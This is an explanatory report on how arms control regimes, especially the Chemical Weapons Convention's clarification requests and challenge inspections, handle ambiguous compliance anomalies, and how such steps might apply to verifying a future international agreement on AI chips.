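# Resolving ambiguous anomalies in verification regimes: clarification requests, access, consultative commissions, and their use in an AI chip agreement

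## What an ambiguous anomaly is and why treaties put steps before an accusation

States that sign an arms control agreement usually agree on ways to check one another's compliance, and these checks occasionally turn up something that could be either cheating or nothing important. Treaties handle such findings in steps, typically starting with a private question and moving to a formal decision that a party has broken the agreement only as a last resort.

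Suppose two rival states have agreed to limit how they use AI chips, the specialised processors that companies run by the thousand to train and operate large AI models. Every chip in a monitored data centre sends a signed message once an hour, confirming its identity and the version of its firmware (the low-level software built into a device). One night, one chip's messages start failing the check. The monitors would see the same failure whether the small battery that preserves the chip's signing key had run down, a technician had installed a faulty firmware update, or somebody had opened the casing and altered the chip to use it for something the agreement forbids.

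The signed message is an attestation, a report by a chip about its identity, firmware or state that a remote party can check. NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, describes attestation as cryptographically verifying claims about hardware and software. In the usual design, the checking party sends the chip a fresh random number, so that nobody can replay an old message. The chip computes a digital fingerprint of its firmware and signs the fingerprint and the number together, using a secret key it has had since manufacture. The checking party then tests the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved ones. A valid attestation is therefore fairly good evidence about the chip's hardware and configuration, but it doesn't show what the chip has been computing. A missing or invalid attestation is much weaker evidence of anything, because any of these steps can fail for mundane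 reasons.

### The basic terms

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines verification as checking that all parties follow the agreed rules. Verification normally starts from a declaration, in which a party states what it has, where it keeps it and sometimes what it does with it. A declared site is a place listed in the declaration. The paper adapts a distinction from nuclear inspections and divides the verifier's work into establishing that the declaration is true and establishing that it is complete.

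Inspectors may leave seals at a declared site. A seal is a tag, wire or enclosure that shows whether somebody has opened a door, container or server cabinet since the last visit. It doesn't have to keep anyone out, but it should be very hard for an intruder to open and restore without leaving a trace. A cleaner can also break one by accident.

An anomaly is any observation that does not match what a party declared or what the monitors expected, whatever the cause. An anomaly is ambiguous when the evidence at hand fits both a breach and an innocent explanation, as with the silent chip. *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (Chalmers and Wingo, 2024) discusses an older example, underground explosions. The British government has argued that no known remote method can settle beyond doubt whether an underground event was man-made and, if so, nuclear. Even with very good instruments,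 answering that question can require inspectors on site.

Even when the parties agree on the physical facts, they may still doubt whether an act was deliberate or who was responsible. Chalmers and Wingo point out that a state conducting nuclear experiments just below the permitted threshold could briefly exceed it by accident, which would be a real but unplanned violation. It might also be beyond dispute that a test took place in international waters, but not obvious who conducted it.

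A clarification request is a question about a doubtful matter that the treaty obliges a party to answer. The obligation matters because, as Baker and colleagues note, an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a procedural violation in its own right, even where nobody has shown the underlying breach. The last step is a non-compliance finding, a formal decision that a party has broken its obligations. Only the body with the authority to make that decision can issue a finding, so an inspector's suspicion or a foreign minister's speech does not count as one.

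### Two ways to get it wrong

A procedure for resolving ambiguous anomalies can fail by leading to an accusation against an innocent party, or by giving a cheating party time to finish the violation while talks continue. Reducing the risk of one failure tends to increase the risk of the other, as the following example with invented numbers shows.

Say there is a 1% chance that a given party is cheating this month. If it is, an anomaly like the silent chip appears 90% of the time. If it is honest, ordinary faults produce the same anomaly 20% of the time, which is not outlandish when thousands of chips are reporting every hour. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cheating once the anomaly has appeared is

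(0.90 × 0.01) / (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.20 × 0.99) ≈ 0.04

or about 4%. A government that accuses on the strength of the anomaly alone will be wrong some 96 times in 100, even though the monitoring catches nearly every cheat.

The table gives the results of adding a question, and then a site visit, in cases where an anomaly has already appeared. It assumes that an honest party can give a convincing answer 95% of the time, that a cheating party can do so 30% of the time, and that the same odds apply to the site visit.

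| A government accuses after | Honest parties it accuses | Cheating parties it misses | Chance that the accusation is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The anomaly alone | 100% | 0% | 4% |
| An unconvincing answer | 5% | 30% | 39% |
| An unconvincing answer and a failed visit | 0.25% | 51% | 90% |

Each added step before an accusation protects the honest party and makes an eventual accusation far more believable, but it also gives a cheat another chance to avoid being accused. The last row slightly overstates the benefit of the procedure because it treats the question and the visit as independent tests, which they seldom are. An operator with sloppy records will probably do badly at both, even if it is honest, and in that case the visit adds less than the calculation suggests. A treaty could also send inspectors after a convincing answer, which would catch some of the bluffers but would also mean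 more intrusion on everybody else.

The table leaves out time, which may be the cheat's biggest gain. Baker and colleagues are concerned with large-scale computing, by which they mean thousands of AI chips in use for multiple months. A procedure with six steps of a month each would last half a year, long enough for a forbidden training run of that kind to end before anyone reached a decision. Delay also gives an operator the chance to delete logs or move equipment. A patient violator might also commit only small, ambiguous acts that together amount to a serious breach. To deter this, Baker and colleagues suggest penalizing ambiguous acts, either with partial penalties or with penalties applied with some probability.

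The harm from a false public accusation is easy to underrate. The accused party has less reason to grant access the next time, and the accuser's next charge will meet more doubt. Questions can also do harm if a state asks them for show. Chalmers and Wingo concluded from consultations under the chemical and biological weapons conventions that building confidence behind the scenes is easier than resolving concerns in public, because a formal request creates a public platform that states can misuse. That is a good argument for putting a private step first, though it doesn't help much in deciding how long that step should last.

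### The usual order of steps

A tiered procedure tries to keep both errors small by starting with what is cheap and quiet and moving on only if the doubt survives. Put together from several treaties, the general order runs like this:

1. **Recheck.** The monitors test their own instruments and look at the data again.
2. **Question.** They, or another party, send a clarification request.
3. **Access.** Inspectors visit the place or examine the equipment in doubt.
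4. **Commission.** The parties discuss the matter in a consultative commission, a standing body that deals with questions of implementation and compliance.
5. **Inspection on demand.** One party requires a short-notice inspection of a place that another controls. (Under the Chemical Weapons Convention this is the challenge inspection, which no state has ever requested.)
6. **Political decision.** The treaty's governing body decides whether to make a non-compliance finding, and what should follow.

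This sequence is a composite. Some treaties lack a step, some combine two, and a commission may well meet before anyone visits a site. A case also doesn't always have to start at the first step. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, parties with a concern about compliance should "whenever possible, first make every effort to clarify and resolve" it. The same sentence preserves their right to request an on-site inspection, so a party that thinks talk is pointless can make that request immediately. The request then needs 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council.

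The test ban treaty also sets short deadlines for the early steps. According to Chalmers and Wingo, a party that receives a direct question must answer within 48 hours. If the question goes through the Executive Council, the asking party should have a reply within 96 hours of its request. Some of the treaty's concepts are less precise than these deadlines, and Chalmers and Wingo ask whether states would agree on when they had made "every effort". This is untested because the treaty is not in force and will not be until all 44 states on a special list have ratified it.

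Deadlines are one defence against stalling. Another is a holding measure, a temporary action that preserves evidence or stops the doubtful activity without finding anybody at fault. For AI, Baker and colleagues describe a precautionary pause, in which the verifier could demand, in extreme cases, that a party switch off some or all of its AI computing clusters during an investigation. They warn that this could be very expensive. It would be out of all proportion for a single silent chip, where it would be enough to set the chip aside untouched until somebody can examine it.

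### The regimes and where they stand

Four sets of rules supply most of the practical experience with these steps.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons carries out the inspections, and its Technical Secretariat must report doubts about compliance to an Executive Council of member states. According to Chalmers and Wingo, the Council makes the final decision on whether a violation has occurred.

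The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states that have pledged not to acquire nuclear weapons are diverting nuclear material to make them. It does this mainly under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The agency's own inspectors carry out these checks and report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors.

The US-Russian nuclear treaties, which began with the SALT agreements of the 1970s, limited the two countries' long-range nuclear arms, and each side verified the other's compliance. The last of them, New START, allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 18 inspections a year, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *A half-century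 of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

The Open Skies Treaty lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's entire territory to verify for themselves what others are doing. It does not limit any weapons. The treaty has been in force since 2002 and still has 32 parties, but OSCE's *Open Skies Consultative Commission* records that the United States withdrew in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

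The two regimes with a permanent international inspectorate are still running. The strictly bilateral one, whose membership looks most like that of a deal between two AI powers, has lapsed without a replacement. In August 2026, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian daily Kommersant, noted that the two countries had gone half a year without arms control. In November, the American, Chinese and Russian leaders agreed in Shenzhen on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Sputnik. This was a shared statement of concern, with no warhead limits or inspectors.

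### An agreement on AI chips

An AI chip agreement would limit what states and companies may do with very large amounts of computing power. The simplest version caps the size of a training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the US-based Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets its limits in floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs to train a model. The agreement would rest on a coalition led by the United States and China, and compliance would be verified by tracking AI chips. An agreement could also have other rules, such as requiring developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them widely.

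Either way, the monitors would want to know where the chips are and, for most rules, what they are doing. Baker and colleagues describe several sources of evidence: security functions inside the chip, devices that intercept traffic between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, and people, through interviews, whistleblowing and espionage. They judge that the technical methods will probably remain open to evasion until much more research is done. Any of these sources could produce an anomaly, and there would be many possible innocent explanations for it.

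No such agreement exists as of early December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports, but President Trump also said then that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. Chips and export controls were still in dispute when he met President Xi again in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The understanding that the US Treasury Secretary described afterwards was about keeping humans involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). On 1 December, Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* still described an AI treaty with China as something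 the United States might one day want to push for.

One side already tracks chips, for export control. On 30 November NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which verifies which chips they hold and where, for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool now covers more than 100,000 processors. NVIDIA says the tool offers attestation on its two newest chip families, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The proposed Chip Security Act would go further. The committee version, quoted in Rehman (2026), *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would have the Commerce Department require exported chips to have some mechanism for detecting illegal diversion, which might be software, hardware or periodic on-site audits. Eastland's *US Congress moves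 closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence package by 4 December, but it was not yet law.

These measures could supply some of the instruments that a chip agreement would need. They also mean that anomalies like the silent chip may start to appear in real data centres well before any treaty exists. An American company and a US government department would then interpret the results, and other governments would have no commission in which to present their case.

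## Clarification requests under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention that has doubts about another can question it, either directly or through the Executive Council, a group of 41 states that oversees the treaty between the annual conferences of all members. The questioned state has ten days to answer. Governments seem to have asked far more of these questions in private than in public, and the private ones seem to have been much more successful.

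### From a question to a special session

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires members to consult and cooperate on any matter concerning the treaty's purpose or implementation, whether directly, through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) or through the United Nations. Under paragraph 2, a member may also make a bilateral clarification request without anyone's permission. The request can concern anything the member believes casts doubt on another's compliance, or a related matter that worries it and seems ambiguous. The other member must reply as soon as possible, and within ten days at the latest, with enough information to answer the doubt or concern and an explanation of how the information resolves it.

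Requiring an explanation is sensible, because a government could otherwise send a large number of documents and leave the government that asked to find the answer in them. But paragraph 2 gives no one the authority to decide whether an answer is good enough, and it sets no penalty for a bad one. A dissatisfied government can ask again, arrange a visit by mutual consent, take the matter to the Council or demand a challenge inspection. A government can also skip the bilateral question, as it can under the test ban treaty.

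Under paragraph 3, a government can ask the Council to help clarify a situation, and the Council must supply any appropriate information it holds. Under paragraph 4, a government can have the Council obtain an answer from the other government, which starts a longer process.

| Stage | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forwarding the question | The Council, through the OPCW's Director-General | 24 hours after receiving it |
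| Answering | The questioned state | 10 days after receiving it |
| Passing the answer on | The Council | 24 hours after receiving it |
| Further clarification | The requesting state asks and the Council obtains it | None |
| Group of experts | The Council may ask the Director-General to form one | None |
| Special session of the Council | The requesting state asks for it | None |
| Special session of the Conference | The requesting state asks for it | After 60 days without a resolution, or earlier if it thinks the matter urgent |

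The Council must forward the first request but can choose whether to call for experts. They would come from the OPCW's staff if possible, study all the available information and write a factual report. Paragraph 4 gives them no right to visit sites, so they may have little information beyond what the parties and the OPCW already hold. If the requesting state is still unsatisfied, it can ask for a special session of the Council, where the states involved may take part even if they are not members. The Council may then recommend any measure it thinks appropriate.

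The fixed deadlines add up to 12 days. After that, the Council could in principle spend months on further clarification. The 60-day rule in paragraph 7 is meant to prevent this, but it is weaker than it looks, because a special session of the Conference needs the support of a third of the members (65 of 193).

A request to the Council also can't stay private, since paragraph 6 requires the Council to tell all members about it. Under paragraph 5, a state under suspicion can itself ask the Council to clarify its situation, so an honest government doesn't have to wait for its accuser to act.

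### Questions asked in private

The United Kingdom's *Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003), a paper for the treaty's first review conference, gives the best account of private clarification requests. British officials had been checking other members' declarations against published and other information, and the paper describes the kinds of anomaly this can reveal. The amount of chemical agent a state says it made might not match the amount it says it put into weapons. A state might declare that it received chemical weapons from a supplier that has declared no such transfer. Records of destruction might be missing, or a state with a known defensive programme might not have declared it. Any of these could indicate a hidden stockpile or a file lost decades ago.

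The UK sent written questions to several governments. It generally got written answers, and in most cases it held follow-up talks. Some governments invited British officials to visit the facility in question, and some corrected their declarations. In a few cases the UK accepted that it would never be completely sure, because accurate information about the past was no longer available. Other members also asked the UK questions, including about the destruction and conversion of its own former weapons plants.

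In all these cases the UK had chosen not to invoke Article IX formally, which meant giving up the ten-day deadline. That seems worthwhile when the answer lies in forty-year-old records and neither side wants publicity, but it lets an unhelpful government take as long as it likes. The UK kept the formal steps available for that situation and said it might go on to a formal bilateral request, the Council or even a challenge inspection.

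British officials also found that a government's openness and willingness to talk had sometimes been enough to ease their concerns. This is understandable but slightly worrying, since a well-prepared cheat could be open about everything except the violation. The paper doesn't name the countries or give the number of cases, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. The UK was also judging its own diplomacy.

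Formal answers under paragraph 2 rarely become public. One public example is United Kingdom (2010), a reply to another member's concerns that British forces in Iraq had destroyed old chemical weapons in 2006 without submitting a destruction plan. The reply comes close to what paragraph 2 requires. British officials described the 21 corroded canisters of suspected sarin that the troops had recovered, gave the dates and method of destruction, and attached photographs. They argued that no plan was due because the treaty's negotiators had not foreseen such conditions and British troops were in Iraq at its government's invitation. They declined to give the exact locations because they feared this would help insurgents.

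OPCW staff had already checked part of this account. In September 2009 they reviewed the British records and concluded that they appeared consistent with what the UK had reported that April. By then the weapons were long gone, so the staff were checking paperwork more than three years after the event. This may still have been the best check available.

IDSA's *Challenge Inspection Regime of the CWC*, an article from an Indian defence institute, says the OPCW received no clarification requests in its first 16 years and credits mutual trust among the members. At best, that is true only of requests made through the Council, because members had been questioning one another informally for years. One reason for the lack of formal requests may be that the informal ones often resolved members' concerns.

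### The Navalny questions

The best-known formal use of paragraph 2 concerned Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader, who fell ill on a flight within Russia on 20 August 2020. Doctors in Omsk treated him before he went to a hospital in Berlin (Quinn 2021, *45 OPCW States Demand Answers About Navalny*). German experts identified a nerve agent of the Novichok group, and laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed their result. Russia insisted that samples from Omsk contained no trace of the agent. In October 2020 Russia asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, but they could not agree on terms.

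A year later, in October 2021, the UK put four questions to Russia on behalf of 45 mostly Western states. It asked what Russia had done about the incident in light of its obligations under the Convention, what the results were, what else Russia intended to do, and where its planned cooperation with the OPCW stood (Meier and Kelle 2021).

In these questions, the 45 states treated Navalny's poisoning as a possible failure by Russia under Article VII, which obliges members to write the ban into national law and enforce it. They did not ask whether Russian officials had poisoned him or whether Russia still had a Novichok programme. Russia could have replied that its police had been slow, which is far easier for a government to admit than attempted murder. Meier and Kelle saw this approach as a face-saving way out for Russia and the least confrontational one possible under the circumstances.

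Although the request was gently worded, the 45 states announced their questions at a meeting of the Executive Council, in a statement that the OPCW (2022) later circulated, and asked for the questions to go to every member. The United States backed the request and said outright that Russian agents had poisoned Navalny. Russia used the same paragraph to demand information from Germany and, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*, proposed that the Director-General tell all the members about its demand. Both sides chose the kind of publicity that Chalmers and Wingo warn about, even though paragraph 2 would have let them write to one another privately.

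Russia replied on 7 October, well within the deadline, with 235 pages that Meier and Kelle describe as a collection of official correspondence, news articles and parliamentary questions from a far-right German party. It also sent counter-questions to several European governments, likewise under paragraph 2, and they replied on 18 October. In its *Request for Circulation of a Document* (2021), the Russian Federation accepted that these replies were on time but called them "bereft of substance". The United Kingdom (2021) told that year's conference that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions".

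Some of Russia's counter-questions appeared reasonable. It asked for the exact formula of the poison, which any police force investigating a poisoning would want, and complained that Germany had insisted on removing the formula from the OPCW's published report. Other questions seem designed to suggest a plot. Russia asked, for example, who had accompanied Navalny on the plane and why Germany and Britain were supposedly hiding the role of one of his colleagues.

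The European governments mostly directed Russia to its own evidence. The UK pointed out that Russian doctors had treated Navalny first and could have taken samples. Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia's questions about Navalny's poisoning* (2021) reports that Sweden referred the question about the formula to Germany, and that France declined a Russian request for legal assistance because it considered Russia responsible for conducting a credible inquiry.

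Germany had already disputed whether Russia could use paragraph 2 in this way. Al-Bab's *Syria faces chemical weapons deadline* (2020) reports Germany's argument that the paragraph covers only doubts about compliance and related ambiguous matters, and so did not apply to Russia's request for consultations. Germany may well have been right, but the treaty does not say who settles such an objection when the question is bilateral, so each government decided for itself which questions were proper and which answers were adequate.

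The Council procedure was still available. The United Kingdom's *Letter dated 18 November 2021* (2021) brought the British notes to the United Nations, and 55 states backed a further statement at the OPCW's conference. Calling a special session would have required the support of 65.

By contrast, the UK did not invoke Article IX after an earlier poisoning, the March 2018 nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in the English city of Salisbury. Meier and Kelle note that Russia, not the UK, proposed consultations under paragraph 2. The UK was not strictly required to consult, and it had already argued in its 2003 paper that consultations would not suit every concern. But that argument was about cases urgent enough for an immediate challenge inspection, and the UK did not request one after the Salisbury attack either.

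Geography probably explains part of the difference. British investigators could examine the scene in Salisbury themselves, but Navalny was poisoned in Russia, where only Russia could investigate. A drawback of skipping the clarification request was that Russia could say it had offered to talk.

### Requests through the Council since 2025

Members have recently begun to use paragraph 4 as well. According to the OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026), Mauritania, Chad and Benin asked the Council to obtain clarification from Sudan. Sudan answered, and in July 2025 the Council noted both the requests and the answer. At its next session, the Council decided to "remain seized" of the matter, meaning it would keep the matter open. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* shows that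 in October 2026, more than a year after Sudan's answer, the UK was still calling on Sudan to finish its national investigation and share the findings.

The other request also concerned Navalny. He died in a Russian prison in February 2024, and two years later Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin found in certain frogs. On 5 March 2026 the five governments asked the Council to obtain clarification from Russia, and the question went to Russia the same day. The OPCW's *Circulation of the Response by the Russian Federation* (2026) dates the reply to 13 March, two days before the deadline. The Council, which was meeting that week, decided to keep this matter under consideration too.

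The procedure ran exactly on time, but it does not appear to have changed anybody's mind. The five governments had reached their conclusion before they asked. The UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* says that only Russia had the means, motivation and opportunity. The Czech Republic (2026), supporting the request, told the Council that the toxin's presence had no "plausible benign explanation". On that view, the finding was unambiguous, and the request served mainly to put Russia's answer on the record.

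Russia argued that epibatidine falls outside the Convention and therefore outside the OPCW's remit, according to Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*. The Director-General disagreed, according to the British statement. That at least gave the members an authoritative opinion on whether the Convention applied, which nobody had supplied in the bilateral exchange between Russia and Germany.

On 4 May, France sent the Council's chair another letter about the request and the Russian reply, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). That was the sixtieth day after the request, when the waiting period for a special session of the Conference ends, so the date was probably deliberate. The positions had hardly changed by the end of the year. In October the UK still held that Russia had "highly likely" used epibatidine, and in November the Russian envoy told the annual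 conference that the campaign against his country was groundless, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*.

Russia followed the Council's March discussion as an observer because it had lost its seat. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win one back, receiving 46 votes to Poland's 117 and Estonia's 111, Interfax-Ukraine reported. Excluding a suspected state keeps it from voting on its own case, but it also gives that state less reason to treat the Council as a fair place to answer questions.

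The war in Ukraine has also led to a dispute over riot control agents, chemicals such as tear gas that police may use but that the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The UK told the Council in October that Russia uses them systematically, and Russia accuses Ukraine of the same. In July 2026, RIA Novosti reported Russian allegations that Ukrainian forces had used munitions containing chloropicrin, a choking agent, on 6 January and 17 April. Russia's envoy said he expected a concrete reaction from the OPCW.

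Russia had also asked the OPCW in July 2025 for technical help investigating such incidents. Russia's envoy was still hoping for a positive response in March 2026, according to TASS's *Kiev's use of chemicals, West's anti-Russian campaign*. A technical mission could collect samples, which an exchange of notes cannot do, although the planned 2020 visit to Russia fell through because of disagreement over its terms.

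### An admitted shortfall

In 2011 the members faced a different kind of problem, in which nobody disputed the facts. The Convention had given them ten years from 1997 to destroy their chemical weapons and allowed an extension of at most five years, to 29 April 2012. *The OPCW’s Arrangements for Missed Destruction Deadlines Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2014) describes what happened when the two largest holders could not meet this deadline. By the end of 2011 Russia had destroyed about 60% of its 40,000 tons and the United States about 90% of its 28,000 tons. The United States had warned as early as 2006 that it didn't expect to finish in time. Libya was also going to be late, after a breakdown at its disposal plant and then a civil war.

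The Conference used its general power to decide any question within the treaty's scope to deal with states that were late in destroying their chemical weapons. Under its decision of 1 December 2011, these states would continue destroying their weapons under inspection and at their own expense, and would submit plans with completion dates. Russia proposed December 2015, Libya December 2016 and the United States September 2023. The members could also have amended the treaty, which is slow, or used Article XII, under which the Conference may suspend the rights of a member that fails to correct a compliance problem, but the Council did not consider Article XII viable.

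The decision contained no finding that any country had broken the treaty. Iran objected to this and wanted the Conference to recognise the non-compliance, report it to the United Nations and set a very short time limit for finishing. Iran was not an impartial critic of the United States, but its complaint about the open-ended timetable was fair. The United States had chosen its own date, which was more than eleven years after the final deadline.

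The 2014 article compares the arrangement to the procedures of environmental treaties such as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which aim to bring a state back into compliance without accusing it of wrongdoing. The arrangement did fairly well by that standard. Russia finished destroying its chemical weapons in 2017, nearly two years behind its plan, and the United States finished in July 2023, slightly ahead of its own. A formal finding of breach might have satisfied Iran, but it probably wouldn't have sped up the destruction.

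The conditions were unusually favourable because the late states had declared their stockpiles and admitted the delay, and inspectors could measure progress in tons. An AI chip agreement could use a similar arrangement for a party that admits it can't install monitoring equipment on time, but it would not help with a party that denies having the chips.

In February 2012 the Council also accepted a late timetable for destroying the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China, endorsing a joint plan by the two countries. The OPCW carried out 14 inspections at the sites in 2025, and in March 2026 the Council again urged Japan to finish the work as early as possible.

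## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention and why they have gone unused

A government that doesn't trust another member's answers can demand that OPCW inspectors visit any place under that member's control, declared or not, and that member has no right to refuse. Members have been able to demand these inspections since 1997, but none had done so by July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). There has been no public sign of a request since. The lack of requests needs some explaining, because during those years members accused one another of stockpiling and using chemical weapons, and three of them bombed a suspected site.

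### One inspection, hour by hour

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, and Part X of its Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, contain the rules for challenge inspections. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes a workshop at which 28 experts from eight countries discussed an imaginary example. In it, the United States suspects the republic of Erehwon of making chemical weapons at an undeclared 700-acre industrial complex. The evidence is ambiguous. A doctor has passed on a worker's remark about "gas warfare agents". Two managers have argued on the phone about a shortage of chemicals, including an ingredient of nerve agent. Infrared images show unusual activity at night.

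At 7:45 on Monday 1 July 2002, the Americans deliver their request to the Director-General and fax it to all 41 members of the Executive Council. The request must name the country, the point of entry, the size and type of the site and the observer the United States wants to send. It must also specify which provisions Erehwon may be breaking and include "all appropriate information" behind the concern. The United States can give the exact location later, as long as the Director-General can still give Erehwon 12 hours' notice of it. Tucker recommends withholding the location at first, because news of the request will probably leak from the Council.

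The table assumes that the team lands at noon on Wednesday and that everybody then uses all the time the treaty allows.

| Event | Time limit | Latest time in the example |
|---|---|---|
| The Director-General acknowledges the request | 1 hour | Monday 1 July, 08:45 |
| The Council can stop the inspection | 12 hours after receiving the request | Monday, 19:45 |
| Erehwon receives the request and the location | At least 12 hours before the team lands | Wednesday, 00:00 |
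| The team lands | As soon as possible | Wednesday, 12:00 (assumed) |
| Erehwon starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing | Thursday, 00:00 |
| Erehwon accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after landing | Thursday, 12:00 |
| The team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours after landing (24 at a declared facility) | Friday, 00:00 |
| Talks about the perimeter end | 72 hours after the team reaches the site | Monday 8 July, 00:00 |
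| Erehwon gives access inside | 108 hours after landing | Monday 8 July, 00:00 |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours, unless Erehwon agrees to more | Thursday 11 July, 12:00 |
| The team submits a preliminary report | 72 hours after returning to base | About 15 July |
| Erehwon sees the draft final report | 20 days after the inspection | 31 July |
| The team submits the final report | 30 days after the inspection | 10 August |

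The Wednesday arrival is slightly optimistic. The scenario calls for 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that fly to Erehwon have only 20 free seats a day between them. Tucker suggests sending a small advance team to start talks at the airport.

In the worst case, Erehwon has five days between learning the location and letting inspectors inside. During that time, once the inspectors reach the perimeter, they can check departing trucks and take samples of air, soil and waste water from a 50-metre band around the outside.

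Much of the delay comes from negotiating the perimeter, the boundary of the area to inspect. The requesting state draws it at least ten metres outside any building. The inspected state can propose another line, which becomes final if the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, by the law student Greengarden, assumed that Syria would propose a smaller area, but paragraph 17 of Part X rules this out, because the alternative must contain the whole requested area. Tucker points out that a larger area can still be a problem, because it keeps the inspectors further from sensitive buildings while they wait and gives the host more places to hide things.

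Whatever the final perimeter, the host must give access within the area originally requested within 108 hours of the team's landing. The US Defense Department regards the full 108 hours as the host's absolute right, although others dispute this. At declared chemical plants, the host can spend no more than three hours on a briefing and the inspection plan once the team reaches the final perimeter, so inspectors could be inside about 27 hours after landing.

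The final report covers the facts and how well the host cooperated. Every member receives it, and the Council then reviews whether any non-compliance has occurred.

### Limits on the Council and on the inspectors

A challenge inspection goes ahead unless the Council votes to stop it. The Council may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the treaty, and it needs the votes of three-quarters of all its members, or 31 out of 41. Neither the requesting state nor the inspected state can vote. Because the threshold counts all members, absences and abstentions help the inspection go ahead. If both states sit on the Council, nine among the other 39 members are enough. Tucker notes that many delegates work in Brussels rather than The Hague and might not get instructions from their governments in time to vote.

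Under the test ban treaty, by contrast, an inspection needs 30 votes in favour, so undecided governments effectively count against it. Under the chemical convention, a state could probably get its inspection even if most governments preferred not to take sides. Greengarden counted 12 Council members that had condemned Syria's chemical attacks and supported the air strikes of April 2018, enough for an inspection to go ahead.

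The inspected state's main protection is managed access, which lets inspectors settle the question while the host protects unrelated secrets. The host can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, or have inspectors choose a random selection of buildings to enter. It can also limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals or their breakdown products, which protects a company's recipes. In exceptional cases, it can allow only individual inspectors into part of the site.

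If the host covers a machine or closes a room, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that the hidden part is unrelated to the suspected breach. It might lift part of the cover or let an inspector look in from the doorway. The host may restrict access to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation.

British officials tested this in mock inspections of government facilities. According to Tucker, they concluded that a host can provide some form of access to any building, however sensitive. They also found that inspectors became suspicious when their hosts seemed too helpful. In one exercise, the person playing the requesting state's observer had a list of intelligence to collect, so the hosts confined him to a small room. He called a press conference and accused them of hiding essential information. Under the Convention, a host can refuse an observer altogether,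 but the final report will record the refusal.

Private property also complicates challenge inspections. The host must allow the greatest possible access, but it may take into account its constitutional rules on property and searches. In the United States, the authorities need a separate criminal warrant for each owner of a site who doesn't consent to the inspection.

After the inspection, the Council also considers whether the requesting state abused its right to ask for one. If so, it can consider whether that state should pay some of the cost. The drafters evidently worried more about blocked inspections than about unnecessary ones, since this charge would only mildly deter a rich government and would not spare an innocent state the inspection.

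### Why nobody has asked

The United States said in 2000 that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and had several thousand tons of chemical agent. Iran denied this, and the United States never requested an inspection. According to Greengarden, Tucker suggested that the United States may not have wanted to reveal its intelligence. This is plausible because every Council member receives the request, and the workshop papers list Iran as a member in 2002, so the United States would have been sending its evidence to Iran. But it could have decided how much information was "appropriate", and its observer could have told the inspectors more in confidence.

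Fear of retaliation may also have mattered, because Iran could have demanded an inspection of an American military site in return. The US armed forces seem not to have wanted one. Tucker reports that the briefings at US military sites were among the worst in any practice inspection, because the hosts tended to make them as uninformative as possible.

Greengarden proposes that several states make a request together, so that no one state becomes the obvious target for retaliation. He also expects the Council to dismiss a retaliatory request as frivolous. But dismissal would require 31 votes, and he argues that nobody could stop an American request because 31 votes are hard to get. Any country with ten or so friendly or cautious governments on the Council would have the same advantage.

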